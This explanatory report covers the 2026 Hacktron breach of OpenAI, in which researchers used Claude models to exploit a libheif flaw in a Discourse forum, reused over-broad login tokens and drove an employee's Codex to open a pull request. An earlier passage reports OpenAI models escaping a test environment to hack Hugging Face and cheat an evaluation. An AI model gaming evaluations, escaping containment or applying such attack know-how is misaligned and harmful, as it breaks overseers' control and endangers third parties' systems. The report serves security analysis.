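# The 2026 breach of OpenAI by Hacktron researchers, and Fortune's warning to other companies

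## What Fortune reported and which hack it meant

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into the online community forum of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. From there they reached OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through one of those accounts, the company's internal source code repository. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, helped them and that the attack took less than 72 hours. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped and told OpenAI about the flaws. The press began covering the hack on 17 September, and five days later the business magazine Fortune warned that it should worry every company.

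### The newsletter of 22 September

The warning appeared in Eye on AI, a newsletter by Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn. The issue, *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026), was mainly about diplomacy. It opened with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who had met a Chinese delegation in New York on 20 September and announced further talks about a hotline for AI incidents that raise national security concerns. The subtitle advertised the warning as "Plus: Why the recent hack of OpenAI should worry every company." The newsletter's web address has "every CEO" instead of "every company", and the list of contents at the top has no entry for the warning.

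Neither phrase names Hacktron, so the link to its breach is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The victim of a "hack of OpenAI" is OpenAI, which rules out the incident that had kept the company in the news since July, in which its own AI models did the hacking. "Recent" fits a story that the press had picked up five days earlier. Fortune's *Hacking* page lists no other break-in at OpenAI between 1 and 22 September. It lists three stories about out-of-control OpenAI agents, but they are from 24 to 26 September, after the newsletter.

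### Other incidents at OpenAI

A reader could easily confuse the two July incidents. On 21 July, four days before Hacktron's breach, OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. They did it to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. OpenAI took days to realise that its own model was responsible, according to Stimson (2026), in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Its researchers had deliberately turned off the safety guardrails for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI still expected such attacks "to become more commonplace", in a statement quoted by Rowe (2026) in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*. On 1 September,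 Kahn (2026) drew lessons from the post-mortems in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, under a headline about the need for all companies to rethink how they secure AI agents. Kahn's newsletter therefore carried two general warnings to business within three weeks, one about AI agents that attack on their own and one about people who attack with an AI's help. The defences against these only partly overlap. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Axios that every company should be able to spot an AI operating inside its network. That ability would have been little help in detecting Hacktron, because the AI that accessed OpenAI's internal code was OpenAI's own, working under a real employee's login.

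*2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Digital Trends and Hollingworth, 2024) describes an older "OpenAI hack" from early 2023, in which an intruder got into an internal forum where employees discussed new technology. According to the article, OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. In another case, in May 2026, hackers compromised two employees' devices through a poisoned version of the coding library TanStack, according to Briefs.co's *OpenAI Hit by Supply Chain Attack Through Coding Library TanStack* (2026).

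### The terms

The argument about Hacktron's breach depends on two security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, like a window latch that doesn't fully catch. An exploit is a program or file that makes use of a vulnerability, like a strip of plastic cut to lift that latch. Knowing about a vulnerability does not give someone an exploit, and making one can be the hard part.

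Some exploits do little more than crash a program. One of the worst outcomes for the victim is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on the victim's computer over a network.

Single sign-on, or SSO, means using one account to log in to several separate services, as when a shopping site offers a "Sign in with Google" button. The shop then relies on Google to know who the customer is. What passes between them is a token, a piece of data that proves a user has signed in and what they may do. A festival wristband does the same job. Staff check the ticket once, at the gate, and from then on the people behind the bar look only at the wristband, so a thief who gets hold of one can drink on somebody else's account. (The units of text by which AI companies bill their customers are a different thing, AI tokens.)

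Programmers keep their work in a repository, a store of source code and its history. It is like a shared document that keeps every earlier draft. A pull request, or proposed change to the code, is like a suggested edit that the document's owner can accept or ignore. Some companies keep most of their code in a single repository, called a monorepo, instead of spreading it over many.

A coding agent is an AI system, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, that reads, writes and runs code for a user. If a company connects one to its systems, the agent can work there unattended, but anyone who can send it instructions in the user's name can use its access too.

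A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities within stated rules. OpenAI runs one through the company Bugcrowd, and Hacktron's researchers sent their report there.

### Who Hacktron is

The three researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, published their account on Hacktron's blog under the title *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, cited by their online handles). Most of what anyone outside OpenAI knows about the breach comes from that post. It dates the breach to 25 July and describes the harmless pull request as a way to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. In *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, Collins (2026) calls them "white hat hackers", the usual term for people who break in so that the owner can fix the hole.

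Hacktron also sells security services, and the menu above its blog post has entries for services, pricing and customers, and a button to book a demonstration. OpenAI paid $6,500 for the report, according to Li (李) in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that drew partly on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. That is not much money when split among three specialists, and worldwide headlines about a start-up that hacked OpenAI are presumably worth much more to the firm.

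Hacktron's commercial interest is hardly a reason to doubt that the breach happened. Discourse, which makes the forum's software, confirmed the flaw on its side and issued a security advisory on 28 July, and Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed on the day of the report that it had fixed its own. Hacktron's commercial interest matters more for what it emphasizes and for anything only it could see. As a small example, the researchers write of "multiple" employees' accounts, while the Wall Street Journal's version, as Li relays it, mentions a single employee's. Both can be true if the team got into several accounts and used one to reach the code. The 72 hours start when the researchers found the flaw, so they leave out the years in which the team learned where to look.

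### The case for the warning

The subtitle gives no reasons, so the argument that follows comes from reporters and commentators who wrote about the breach, not from Kahn.

Fortune's warning starts from how ordinary the weak points were. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) summarizes the route as a flaw in the forum plus a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on. Neither is specific to AI laboratories. Many companies run a customer forum or help site on third-party software, and many let one login give access to several systems.

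Hacktron's team had struggled to build a working exploit with Claude Opus 4.8, and Collins credited the release of its successor, Opus 5, with changing that. Li points out that exploits of this type used to take specialists a great deal of analysis and debugging. With human guidance, Opus 5 produced a working one within hours. If that holds generally, more people can carry out attacks, and against more targets. But this was one break-in by three professionals, so it is good evidence of what experts can do with a strong model and very little evidence of what amateurs can do.

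A few years ago, a stolen chatbot account would have exposed its owner's chat history. By 2026, employees could link ChatGPT and Codex to the services they used for work. Li lists GitHub, where many companies keep their repositories, along with Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive among the possible connections. One AI account can therefore inherit the permissions of everything its owner has linked to it. Plumb adds that a monorepo makes a compromised account harder to contain because it does not isolate projects from each other as separate repositories do. Coding agents increase the risk, Plumb says, because their access can be broad and persistent.

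The damage this could have done at OpenAI is less certain. "The scope of what we could theoretically access was huge," the researchers wrote, but they stopped before reading any source code or testing how much further they could get. They did not change OpenAI's software either, since a pull request only proposes a change that somebody still has to accept. Plumb's article therefore urges security teams to separate what a coding agent can read from what it can change or merge.

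The sharpest dissent came from the blogger Rod Trent, whose *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (2026) called the popular story of three researchers and a clever AI "not false" but incomplete. Trent argued that people chose the target and found the weak spot in the forum, and that OpenAI's own login flaw let them get from there into the company. On this view, the breach was a failure of basic security work that happened to involve an AI.

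Trent is probably right about the division of labour. His objection weakens the claim that AI was decisive, which a chief executive worried by Fortune's warning could find reassuring. But it also means that ordinary lapses were enough to breach one of the best-known technology companies in the world, and most companies have such lapses. By Trent's own account, the forum's flaw already had a fix, but nobody had treated it as a security fix, and even a conscientious IT department can easily miss an update like that.

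The weakest part of the warning is the step from OpenAI to "every" company. The full attack requires an outward-facing service with a flaw, a login that carries an intruder from that service to employees' accounts, and an AI agent that those employees have connected to something valuable. If a firm's staff have connected no such agent, the attack cannot reach its last stage, although an intruder in the firm's forum could still do harm. OpenAI is also an unusually attractive target, and someone willing to spend days breaking into it might not make the same effort against a regional furniture maker.

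That last consideration depends on how much expert work an exploit takes. As long as it took a lot, and experts were scarce, obscurity protected the furniture maker fairly well. If a model can do most of that work in a few hours, and then adapt the exploit to the next company that runs the same software, obscurity offers much less protection.

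## How the researchers got from a forum image to OpenAI's internal code

Hacktron's researchers suspected a weakness in OpenAI's login system before they had a way to exploit it. OpenAI's help forum, community.openai.com, had a "Sign in with OpenAI" button. As rootxharsh and colleagues explain, the team had studied OpenAI's other services and guessed that someone who controlled the forum might be able to get into those too. They had to take over the forum to test this.

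### The image upload

The researchers had looked at Discourse, the forum's software, before and did not consider it an easy target. But Discourse, like nearly all software, relies on components that other people write and maintain, and one of those might be weaker. On 23 July they began to trace what happens to a picture after a user uploads it.

A forum has to check that an uploaded file is an image, and it may have to convert the file into another format. Discourse normally checks files with a tool called FastImage. FastImage can't read HEIF and HEIC files, the usual photo formats of iPhones, so Discourse passed those to ImageMagick, a common image-conversion program. ImageMagick decoded them with an open-source library called libheif. Anyone who could upload a picture could therefore control the exact bytes that libheif processed.

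That was dangerous because the forum's copy of libheif had a flaw called a buffer overflow. A decoder reserves a stretch of memory for the picture it is about to unpack, but a malformed file could make this one write past the end of that stretch. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, such an overflow lets an attacker change program data that is normally out of reach and put malicious code in its place.

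Discourse relied on libheif to handle files from strangers safely, and an up-to-date copy would have handled this one. Trent reports that the forum ran version 1.19.7, from the Linux distribution Debian. libheif's developers had fixed the faulty code a year earlier but had not labelled the change as a security fix, and it had not reached Debian's package.

Discourse later confirmed the flaw, listed as CVE-2026-32882 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. The rating covers what an attacker can do to a Discourse server, but not the other systems an attacker can reach through it. At OpenAI, those systems mattered far more than the forum.

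Discourse's developers had dealt with a similar problem weeks before. OSV's *CVE-2026-55420* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database dated 9 July, describes a different flaw that could let an attacker take control of the server with an uploaded PDF. It affected only forums with certain unusual settings, but it also involved the risk of a program on the server opening a complicated file made by a stranger.

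### Control of the forum server

The researchers knew where libheif would overflow, but they couldn't yet use the overflow to take control of anything. Modern operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory, a protection called address space layout randomization (ASLR), so an attacker who can overwrite memory still doesn't know which addresses to target. The team's early exploit worked only with ASLR switched off. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released while they were stuck, got past ASLR within hours.

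The researchers tested the new exploit on their own copy of Discourse, then on a forum they had set up with Discourse's cloud service. On 25 July, between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, they used it on OpenAI's forum. They could now run their own commands on the server and had administrator access to the forum.

Discourse, not OpenAI, hosted the server for OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI's bug bounty explicitly excluded tests against it. This contradicts part of *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service 第一财经 (Yicai), which calls the whole operation an authorised security test. In its comment on the award, which rootxharsh and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI recognised only the flaw on its own side and not "the actions against Discourse." The researchers therefore had permission for, at most, the second half of the operation.

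An intruder with administrator powers on a forum can read private messages, alter posts and copy the member list, but this rarely threatens the business. At many companies the damage would have mostly ended there. OpenAI's forum server, however, also received login tokens from OpenAI.

### "Sign in with OpenAI"

In a normal single sign-on, clicking the button sends a member's browser to OpenAI's login page at auth.openai.com, where OpenAI checks the password and anything else it asks for. OpenAI then sends the browser back to the forum with proof that the check succeeded. The forum never handles the password, so an intruder there can't steal it. For that reason, security specialists generally prefer single sign-on to having every small website keep its own list of passwords.

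The arrangement is only as safe as the token that the forum receives. The forum needs only confirmation that the person is a certain OpenAI user, and perhaps their name and email address. The company that issues the token can therefore limit which service it is for, what the holder may do with it and when it expires. ChatGPT's servers should then reject a token meant for the forum.

OpenAI did not limit its login tokens tightly enough. 第一财经 reports that some of the tokens the researchers obtained from the forum server also worked elsewhere, and that some belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers could use the tokens to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Hacktron calls the cause a misconfiguration, meaning a fault in how OpenAI had set up its login system. OpenAI revoked the affected tokens and sessions and narrowed the permissions of forum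 login tokens, which suggests that the tokens had allowed more than a forum needs.

The victims only had to have logged in to the company's real forum through its real login page. In an ordinary phishing attack, someone has to click a link or type a password into a fake page, and a well-trained employee may notice. A better password or a code sent to a phone would not have protected the victims, because a token stands for a login that has already succeeded.

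The number of people at risk is unclear. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, writes that the flaw potentially covered a large number of accounts, since OpenAI uses the forum for community support. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) limits the group to active forum members. That is plausible, because login tokens usually expire, and someone who last visited in 2024 had probably left no usable token. But the flaw stayed open until 25 July, so an intruder who remained on the server could have waited for more people to sign in.

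OpenAI's staff used the forum alongside its customers, which turned a privacy problem into a way into the company. According to Deutscher, the system that logged employees in to the forum also manages their access to sensitive internal systems. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since many companies use one login system for everything, partly so they can shut out a departing employee in one step. But they then have to make sure that a login for something trivial can't be used to get into something important.

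Hacktron's researchers said explicitly that this part of the attack had nothing to do with Discourse, according to Trent. An intruder could have reached the same accounts through any service that used the same OpenAI login, whether OpenAI or another company ran it. If Debian had shipped the corrected libheif in time, the researchers could not have used the image flaw and would have needed a different flaw, in the forum or in another service behind the same login. The rest of the attack would have worked the same way.

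The login flaw also made OpenAI dependent on the security of outside companies. An employee's ChatGPT account was only as safe as a server that Discourse ran using software from Debian and from the volunteers who maintain ImageMagick and libheif. In principle, a dishonest administrator of that server could have taken the same tokens without an exploit. OpenAI had presumably judged Discourse good enough to run a help forum, but it is unlikely that anyone there had judged it good enough to protect the source code.

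The login flaw alone was not enough. An attacker also had to control a service that received the tokens, which required an exploit that Hacktron's own specialists had struggled to build. Trent puts nearly all the blame on OpenAI's login, and he is right that it did the most damage. But while nobody could break into the forum, the flaw did OpenAI no harm, which may be why it remained.

### From an employee's account to the code

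The researchers took over the accounts of several OpenAI employees, as The Hacker News also reports. One of those employees had connected Codex to the company's GitHub account. According to Plumb, Bradbury and Hacktron's own diagram of the attack, the researchers used this employee's account to reach GitHub through Codex. 第一财经 implies instead that the stolen tokens gave direct access to GitHub.

The researchers gave Codex an instruction, and Codex carried it out with the GitHub access the employee had granted it, so they didn't need to steal a GitHub password or key. Codex accepted the instruction because it came from the employee's logged-in account, and GitHub accepted the request because the employee had approved the connection. Both products worked as intended. The mistake was in OpenAI's login system, which had let the researchers into the employee's account.

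Security researchers had already shown that Codex could be a way into GitHub. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a flaw in Codex that exposed GitHub access tokens, which an attacker could have used to move from one repository to others. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but the fix could not have stopped Hacktron's researchers, because they used the connection between Codex and GitHub in the normal way.

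An intruder using an employee's Codex account can also have the agent search the company's code. Large codebases are confusing, and someone who breaks into one may need days to find anything worth stealing. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that agents can search and navigate code much faster than a human attacker could by hand.

Between 13:30 and 15:30 UTC on 25 July, Hacktron's team had Codex open a pull request in "openai/openai", OpenAI's internal monorepo. The proposed change affected only a README, a text file that describes a project. The pull request was number 1186742. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and discussion threads in a single sequence, so OpenAI's staff and software had already opened more than a million of them. The team stopped all testing at about 15:30.

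By then OpenAI already had a report from the researchers, who had submitted it that morning, between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, once they had confirmed that the forum gave access to other OpenAI products. They used the employee's account several hours later, added the pull request to the report, and messaged friends at OpenAI on X to make sure that someone saw it. The pull request proved that OpenAI's code was within reach, which the researchers could only argue in the morning's report. A critic could still object that they had no need to enter an employee's account after they had described the flaw.

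### How much of the code was exposed

Willison (2025) quoted a former employee who described the monorepo as giant and mostly written in Python. Deutscher reports that people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said it contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets." 第一财经 cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems who compare it to a store of secret recipes but say it holds no model weights.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Someone who stole only the code would learn how OpenAI builds its models but would still have to pay to train one. The code would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, though less so than a finished model. The Express Tribune says the monorepo holds "the core source code for all its AI systems", which may be an overstatement, since it gives no source for "all".

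The Hacktron researchers say they stopped short of reading source code in the monorepo. But OpenAI reviewed the GitHub activity and found limited reading of code and repository metadata (information such as file names and change history), as well as operations that changed code, according to 第一财经. OpenAI found no wholesale copying.

Both accounts can be accurate. To propose a change to a README, a coding agent has to look up the repository, fetch at least that file, and create a separate copy to edit. It may also open other files for context. GitHub would record all of this under the employee's name, even if the people instructing the agent never looked at any code. This explanation is only a guess, but it accounts for both the reading and the code changes that OpenAI found.

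OpenAI's word "limited" describes what three careful people did in about two hours, not what an intruder could have done with the same account over a week. Plumb points out that GitHub grants read access to a whole repository and can't limit it by folder. GitHub's rules on who must approve a change don't restrict what an account can see. If the employee's connection worked in the standard way, it probably gave read access to everything in the monorepo.

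第一财经 reports instead that the researchers could read "some" of the files. No one outside OpenAI can tell whether additional controls limited their access or the researchers just didn't try to read more.

Beyond GitHub, the possible damage depended on which other services, such as Slack or email, each employee had connected. The researchers tested none of these, so their claim that the scope was "huge" is an informed estimate.

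Later, in November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI* summarised a Reuters investigation in which five sources described internal concerns, some from before the launch of ChatGPT, about access to code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI replied that it protects sensitive systems. If staff did have very broad access, one stolen account would have been more useful to a thief. But the reporting does not show what the employee in Hacktron's case could open.

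### The dates

The times below are in UTC. They come from the researchers' post, except for the release date of Opus 5, which comes from Trent, and the start of the press coverage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers begin to examine how Discourse handles uploaded images |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of OpenAI's forum |
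| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the breach to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They use an employee's account to open the pull request, then stop |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the login flaw |
| 25 July (no time given) | The researchers report the image flaw to Discourse |
| 26 July | Discourse replies |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes its security advisory |
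| 1 September | OpenAI pays the bounty and marks the report as resolved |
| 13 September | Date on Hacktron's blog post |
| 17 September | The press begins to cover the breach |

Two news reports give other dates. Deutscher dates the first exploit to 23 June, and both the release of Opus 5 and the report to OpenAI to 24 June. 第一财经 reports that the researchers discovered the image flaw on 25 July, Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and Claude found a working method the next day.

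The June dates are almost certainly off by one month. In Hacktron's timeline, Discourse replied on a Sunday and had a fix by Monday. In 2026, 26 and 27 July fell on a Sunday and a Monday, while the same dates in June fell on a Friday and a Saturday. The Express Tribune, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's interviews, also dates the start of the operation to 23 July. A small piece of independent evidence is a notice OpenAI posted on its forum on 27 July, titled "The OpenAI Developer Community Forum is back!" The title gives no reason for the absence, but an outage over that weekend would fit the July dates well.

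The Chinese version cannot be right that Claude found a working method only on 26 July, because the researchers would then have broken in after OpenAI had confirmed the repair. It also dates Discourse's fix to the day the company heard of the flaw, two days earlier than Hacktron does.

Trent says Opus 5 was released on the evening of 24 July, which fits the timeline only if it was not evening in the United States. The model took about three hours to produce a first working exploit and another four to break into the team's own test forum. If Anthropic had released it at 5 p.m. in California (midnight UTC), those seven hours would have ended after the attack on OpenAI's forum. But CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that the researchers work in India, where evening is morning in California. A release at that time leaves enough time before the attack.

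The 72 hours hold up too. Even if the team started at midnight in India on 23 July, it had finished within 69 hours.

Hacktron's post is dated 13 September, but coverage began on 17 September, and The Express Tribune credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report. Hacktron may have held the post back until the newspaper was ready, or hardly anyone may have noticed it for four days.

### What outsiders can check

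Hacktron and OpenAI agree that there were two flaws, one in the forum's software and one in OpenAI's login system, and that Hacktron's researchers got into a private repository and proposed a change there. These points are fairly reliable because Hacktron benefits from making the breach sound dramatic, while OpenAI benefits from playing it down. Discourse's advisory also confirms the image flaw, and other specialists can check it by testing the affected versions.

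The login flaw is harder to check. OpenAI closed it within a day, and only the three researchers and OpenAI's staff are known to have seen it working. Outsiders can't measure how many accounts those tokens would have opened or how long the system had been set up that way. Outsiders also can't check the files that Codex fetched on 25 July, because OpenAI has the records and has described them only in general terms.

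The most important open question is whether someone else broke in before Hacktron. libheif's fix had been public for about a year, and anyone who compared the old and new code could have found the flaw. Neither Hacktron nor OpenAI has reported an earlier intruder, though Hacktron could hardly have known of one. OpenAI could check its own and GitHub's login records for employee accounts active at unusual times or from unusual places, and Discourse could search whatever data it still has from the forum server. Even these searches could miss a careful thief who worked through an employee's Codex, because the thief's traces would look much like the employee's.

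## What Claude did and what the people did

The Hacktron researchers said that "skilled human guidance remained important" and never claimed that an AI had broken into OpenAI by itself. Cornelißen (2026) quotes that line in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* after comparing their account with the published security advisories, and credits the team with the strategy and the models with making the work faster.

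Some news coverage gave Claude a larger role in the breach. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the team used Claude to get into an employee's ChatGPT account. In the more detailed coverage, Claude's role ended one step earlier, at the forum server.

### Who did which task

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing OpenAI as the target | The researchers |
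| Finding the upload path to libheif | The researchers |
| Finding the unrepaired flaw in libheif | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Building a set-up to test exploits | The researchers |
| Writing the exploit | Claude Opus 5, after Opus 4.8 had failed |
| Adapting it to Discourse's servers | Claude Opus 5, or the researchers with its help |
| Spotting the login flaw | The researchers |
| Opening the pull request | OpenAI's Codex, on the researchers' instructions |
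| Deciding to stop and report | The researchers |

Opus 4.8 found the flaw because the researchers told it where to look. rootxharsh and colleagues gave it a copy of Discourse's software and asked it to check libheif for security problems. After a while it noticed that Debian's package lacked the fix. This was useful, but a patient person could have found the same gap by comparing version numbers, since Cornelißen dates the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to 19 May, two months before the attack. That person would have had to know to check libheif, which came in indirectly with ImageMagick and Debian and isn't in Discourse's own list of components.

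Trent's description of Claude's work begins with the exploit and omits this search, which makes the people's share of the work look a little larger than it was.

The first working exploit ran on a Mac. Discourse's servers have a different type of processor and manage memory differently, and an exploit that depends on the exact layout of memory usually fails when either changes. Cornelißen credits Opus 5 with adapting the exploit to the servers, while Trent writes that the researchers did it. The model probably wrote the code while the people supplied a realistic copy of the server to test it on. Trent lists that test set-up among the human contributions. It was important because a model can correct a failed attempt only if it has information about how the attempt failed.

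The researchers had spent a few months looking for weaknesses at AI companies, and they suspected the login flaw before they broke into the forum. 第一财经 writes that they were surprised when some of the tokens worked outside the forum, which is odd if they had gone in to test that. Perhaps they expected a weaker connection, or did not expect to find employees' tokens.

According to 第一财经, they also decided to end their tests once they realised that sensitive data was within reach. Trent points out that a different team would not have stopped there, and that the exploit would have worked just as well for that team.

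### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same problem

On 24 July, Opus 4.8 wrote the early exploit that worked only with the memory protection ASLR switched off. Discourse leaves ASLR on by default. The researchers tried several more sessions but never got a reliable version. According to 第一财经, they used a special edition of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to vetted security researchers.

Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and the team gave it the same problem in a new session. About three hours later, it had produced the exploit for the Mac. By the next morning, the team had a version that worked on its own copy of Discourse with the normal protections on. Opus 5 then worked autonomously, as Cornelißen describes it, against the team's test forum at Discourse's hosting service, and got in there too. The model declined to attack live systems but still helped the team.

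The contrast is large. Opus 4.8 more likely failed because it lacked the ability than because Anthropic's safeguards stopped it, since an edition for vetted researchers presumably refuses less security work than the ordinary one.

It is harder to say how much of the contrast comes from the new model, because this was one problem with no control. Language models give different answers each time, so a model that fails a task in several sessions may succeed in the next. A fair comparison would have run both models many times with the same instructions and materials. The researchers were trying to get into a forum and had no reason to do that.

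By the time Opus 5 arrived, the researchers also had an exploit that worked under easier conditions, somewhere to test the next one, and a day's experience of what went wrong. A new session removes the model's record of earlier attempts, but the people writing the instructions still remember them. Any improvement in those instructions would have been credited to Opus 5. The team could have checked this quickly by giving Opus 4.8 one more session with whatever they gave Opus 5.

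Newer models are not always better at writing exploits. Willison quotes results from a test called ExploitGym in which Opus 4.7 succeeded less often than the older Opus 4.6.

Nearly everything known about the comparison comes from Hacktron, which CBS News describes as an AI security platform that tests software code. A sudden leap in what AI can do to software is good publicity for such a firm, but so is the reminder that the work still takes skilled people. Hacktron's interests could therefore bias its account in either direction. Anthropic declined to comment, according to 第一财经, though it could probably have added something about how the vetted edition differs from the public one.

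Hacktron's other experiments fit the same trend, with the same reservation about who ran them. In *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, Pedhapati describes needing a week of sessions with an older Opus model to attack an outdated version of Chrome. Pedhapati taught the model nothing about exploitation but had to keep it on track, and eventually lost patience with guiding it. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that three months later, an OpenAI model completed a similar job on a recent version of Chrome with "limited nudges."

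Together, these facts make it likely that Opus 5 was much better at the task. They don't show that another team, working on a different flaw with less preparation, would get an exploit in three hours.

### Cheap skill or a careless login

Many people who commented on the breach concluded that AI had made a rare skill cheap. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that for $200 a month anyone could use these tools to break into a company like OpenAI (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*). 第一财经 says more cautiously that three people did it with their own Claude and Codex subscriptions, and that AI can now do a good part of the work that used to need senior researchers.

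Anthropic has made a similar argument about attacks on flaws that a software maker has already fixed. It wrote that scarce expertise used to limit exploit writing more than any other step in such attacks, and that with the newest models this bottleneck "has largely fallen away." Anthropic sells one of those models, so it is not neutral, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how useful its product is to attackers.

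Fredrikson's "anyone" is an overstatement, because Hacktron's team contributed more than a subscription to Claude. They had spent months on AI companies, and they had the judgement to target a component rather than Discourse's own code. An amateur with the same subscription might well have asked Claude to hack OpenAI and failed.

Sizov also relays a commentator's question about what a state could do if three people could manage this. States worth worrying about already employ people who write exploits, so needing fewer resources to write one probably changes less for them than for a small team.

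Trent disagrees with the emphasis. He stresses that people directed the whole attack, and he blames the design of OpenAI's login, calling it a failure of operational security (OpSec), the everyday work of limiting who can access what. He insists that it was not a failure of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. That seems right, since nothing suggests that Claude pursued a goal of its own.

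But Trent accepts that AI changed something. He writes that the cost of turning a known class of flaw into a working exploit "just collapsed", and that work that used to take a specialist weeks is shrinking to hours. His view of what Claude did is therefore closer to Fredrikson's than his title suggests.

They disagree more about OpenAI. Fredrikson doubts that the company had been neglecting its security lately, and infers that the same thing could happen to anybody. Trent thinks the login was a basic failure, which would mean that a company can protect itself by doing the basics properly. Trent has the better case on this flaw. OpenAI confirmed its repair about 14 hours after the first report, so it could easily have limited the tokens earlier. Fredrikson could reply that finding such a mistake is much harder than fixing it once it has been reported, and that OpenAI, with all its resources,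 had not found this one.

### Without Claude, or without the login flaw

Without AI, the researchers would still have had their target, their suspicion about the login and the path from an uploaded picture to libheif, but they would have had to find the missing fix themselves and then write an exploit that got past ASLR. Three specialists could probably have done it, but not in a night. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

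A month might have been too long. Cornelißen dates Debian's repaired package to 8 August, two weeks after the break-in, and a slower team could have found the hole closed. (This isn't certain, because Hacktron's own report and Discourse's advisory may have hurried Debian along.)

Without AI, the researchers might also never have started. The forum was a hard target outside the bug bounty, and they were still guessing at what they would find behind it. Few people would spend a month of expert work on that, but a few evenings with a model are easy to justify. The breach would have been possible but unlikely, and it almost certainly would not have happened in July.

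Claude was easier to replace. Pedhapati's test suggests that an OpenAI model could have done similar work. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal describes using Claude, apparently a version before Opus 5, to write an exploit that got into the live systems of PostHog, whose product Hacktron used. That may have been easier, because PostHog was running a browser with an important protection turned off.

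If OpenAI had limited its forum tokens properly, Claude's exploit would have worked just as well, but this route would have taken the researchers no further than the forum. Discourse would still have had a serious flaw to fix, but The Wall Street Journal would probably not have written about it.

The attack needed the login flaw, but with more time and patience the researchers could have carried it out without Claude. Trent is therefore right about what caused the breach.

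But the login flaw alone doesn't explain why the breach happened when it did. Using the flaw required breaking into the forum, and in July the effort this team needed to do that fell to about a night's work. A company deciding what to repair should follow Trent and start with its logins, but the falling effort needed for exploits matters more when judging how likely somebody is to test those logins.

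People directed the whole attack, but that is reassuring only if few people have the skills to do so. Picking a famous company takes no training, and asking a model to check a component for missing fixes takes little. Suspecting that a forum login might give access to employees' accounts takes much more, and Claude did not contribute that idea. An amateur with the same exploit could have taken over the forum without thinking to try the tokens elsewhere. But many attackers would be satisfied with a forum's private messages and member list, which they could get without the step that still required an expert.

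## Tests of how well AI models break into systems

Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI once, through one flaw, with a model that happened to come out while they were stuck. A single success doesn't show how often the same method would fail. Testers can measure that by giving several models the same task repeatedly and counting the failures. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, with varying rigour. Some tests only required the model to write an exploit, while others started it inside a simulated company network and required it to take over the rest.

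### Two attempts on Chrome

The tests closest to the OpenAI case came from Hacktron. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Chrome built into Discord, a chat application. Discord was using Chrome 138, which was nine major versions out of date and still had flaws that Google had since fixed. The model had to turn a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, into an exploit that could start a program on the computer. Its exploit eventually opened the calculator, a standard harmless way to show that such an attack works.

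Pedhapati spent $2,283 on 2.3 billion AI tokens over a week, and about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports 1,765 requests, or about $1.30 each. Pedhapati's time probably cost more than the tokens. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* puts the full cost at about $6,283, and if the extra $4,000 is for Pedhapati's time, that comes to $200 an hour. For comparison, a Google programme pays $10,000 for V8 exploits, according to Security Affairs.

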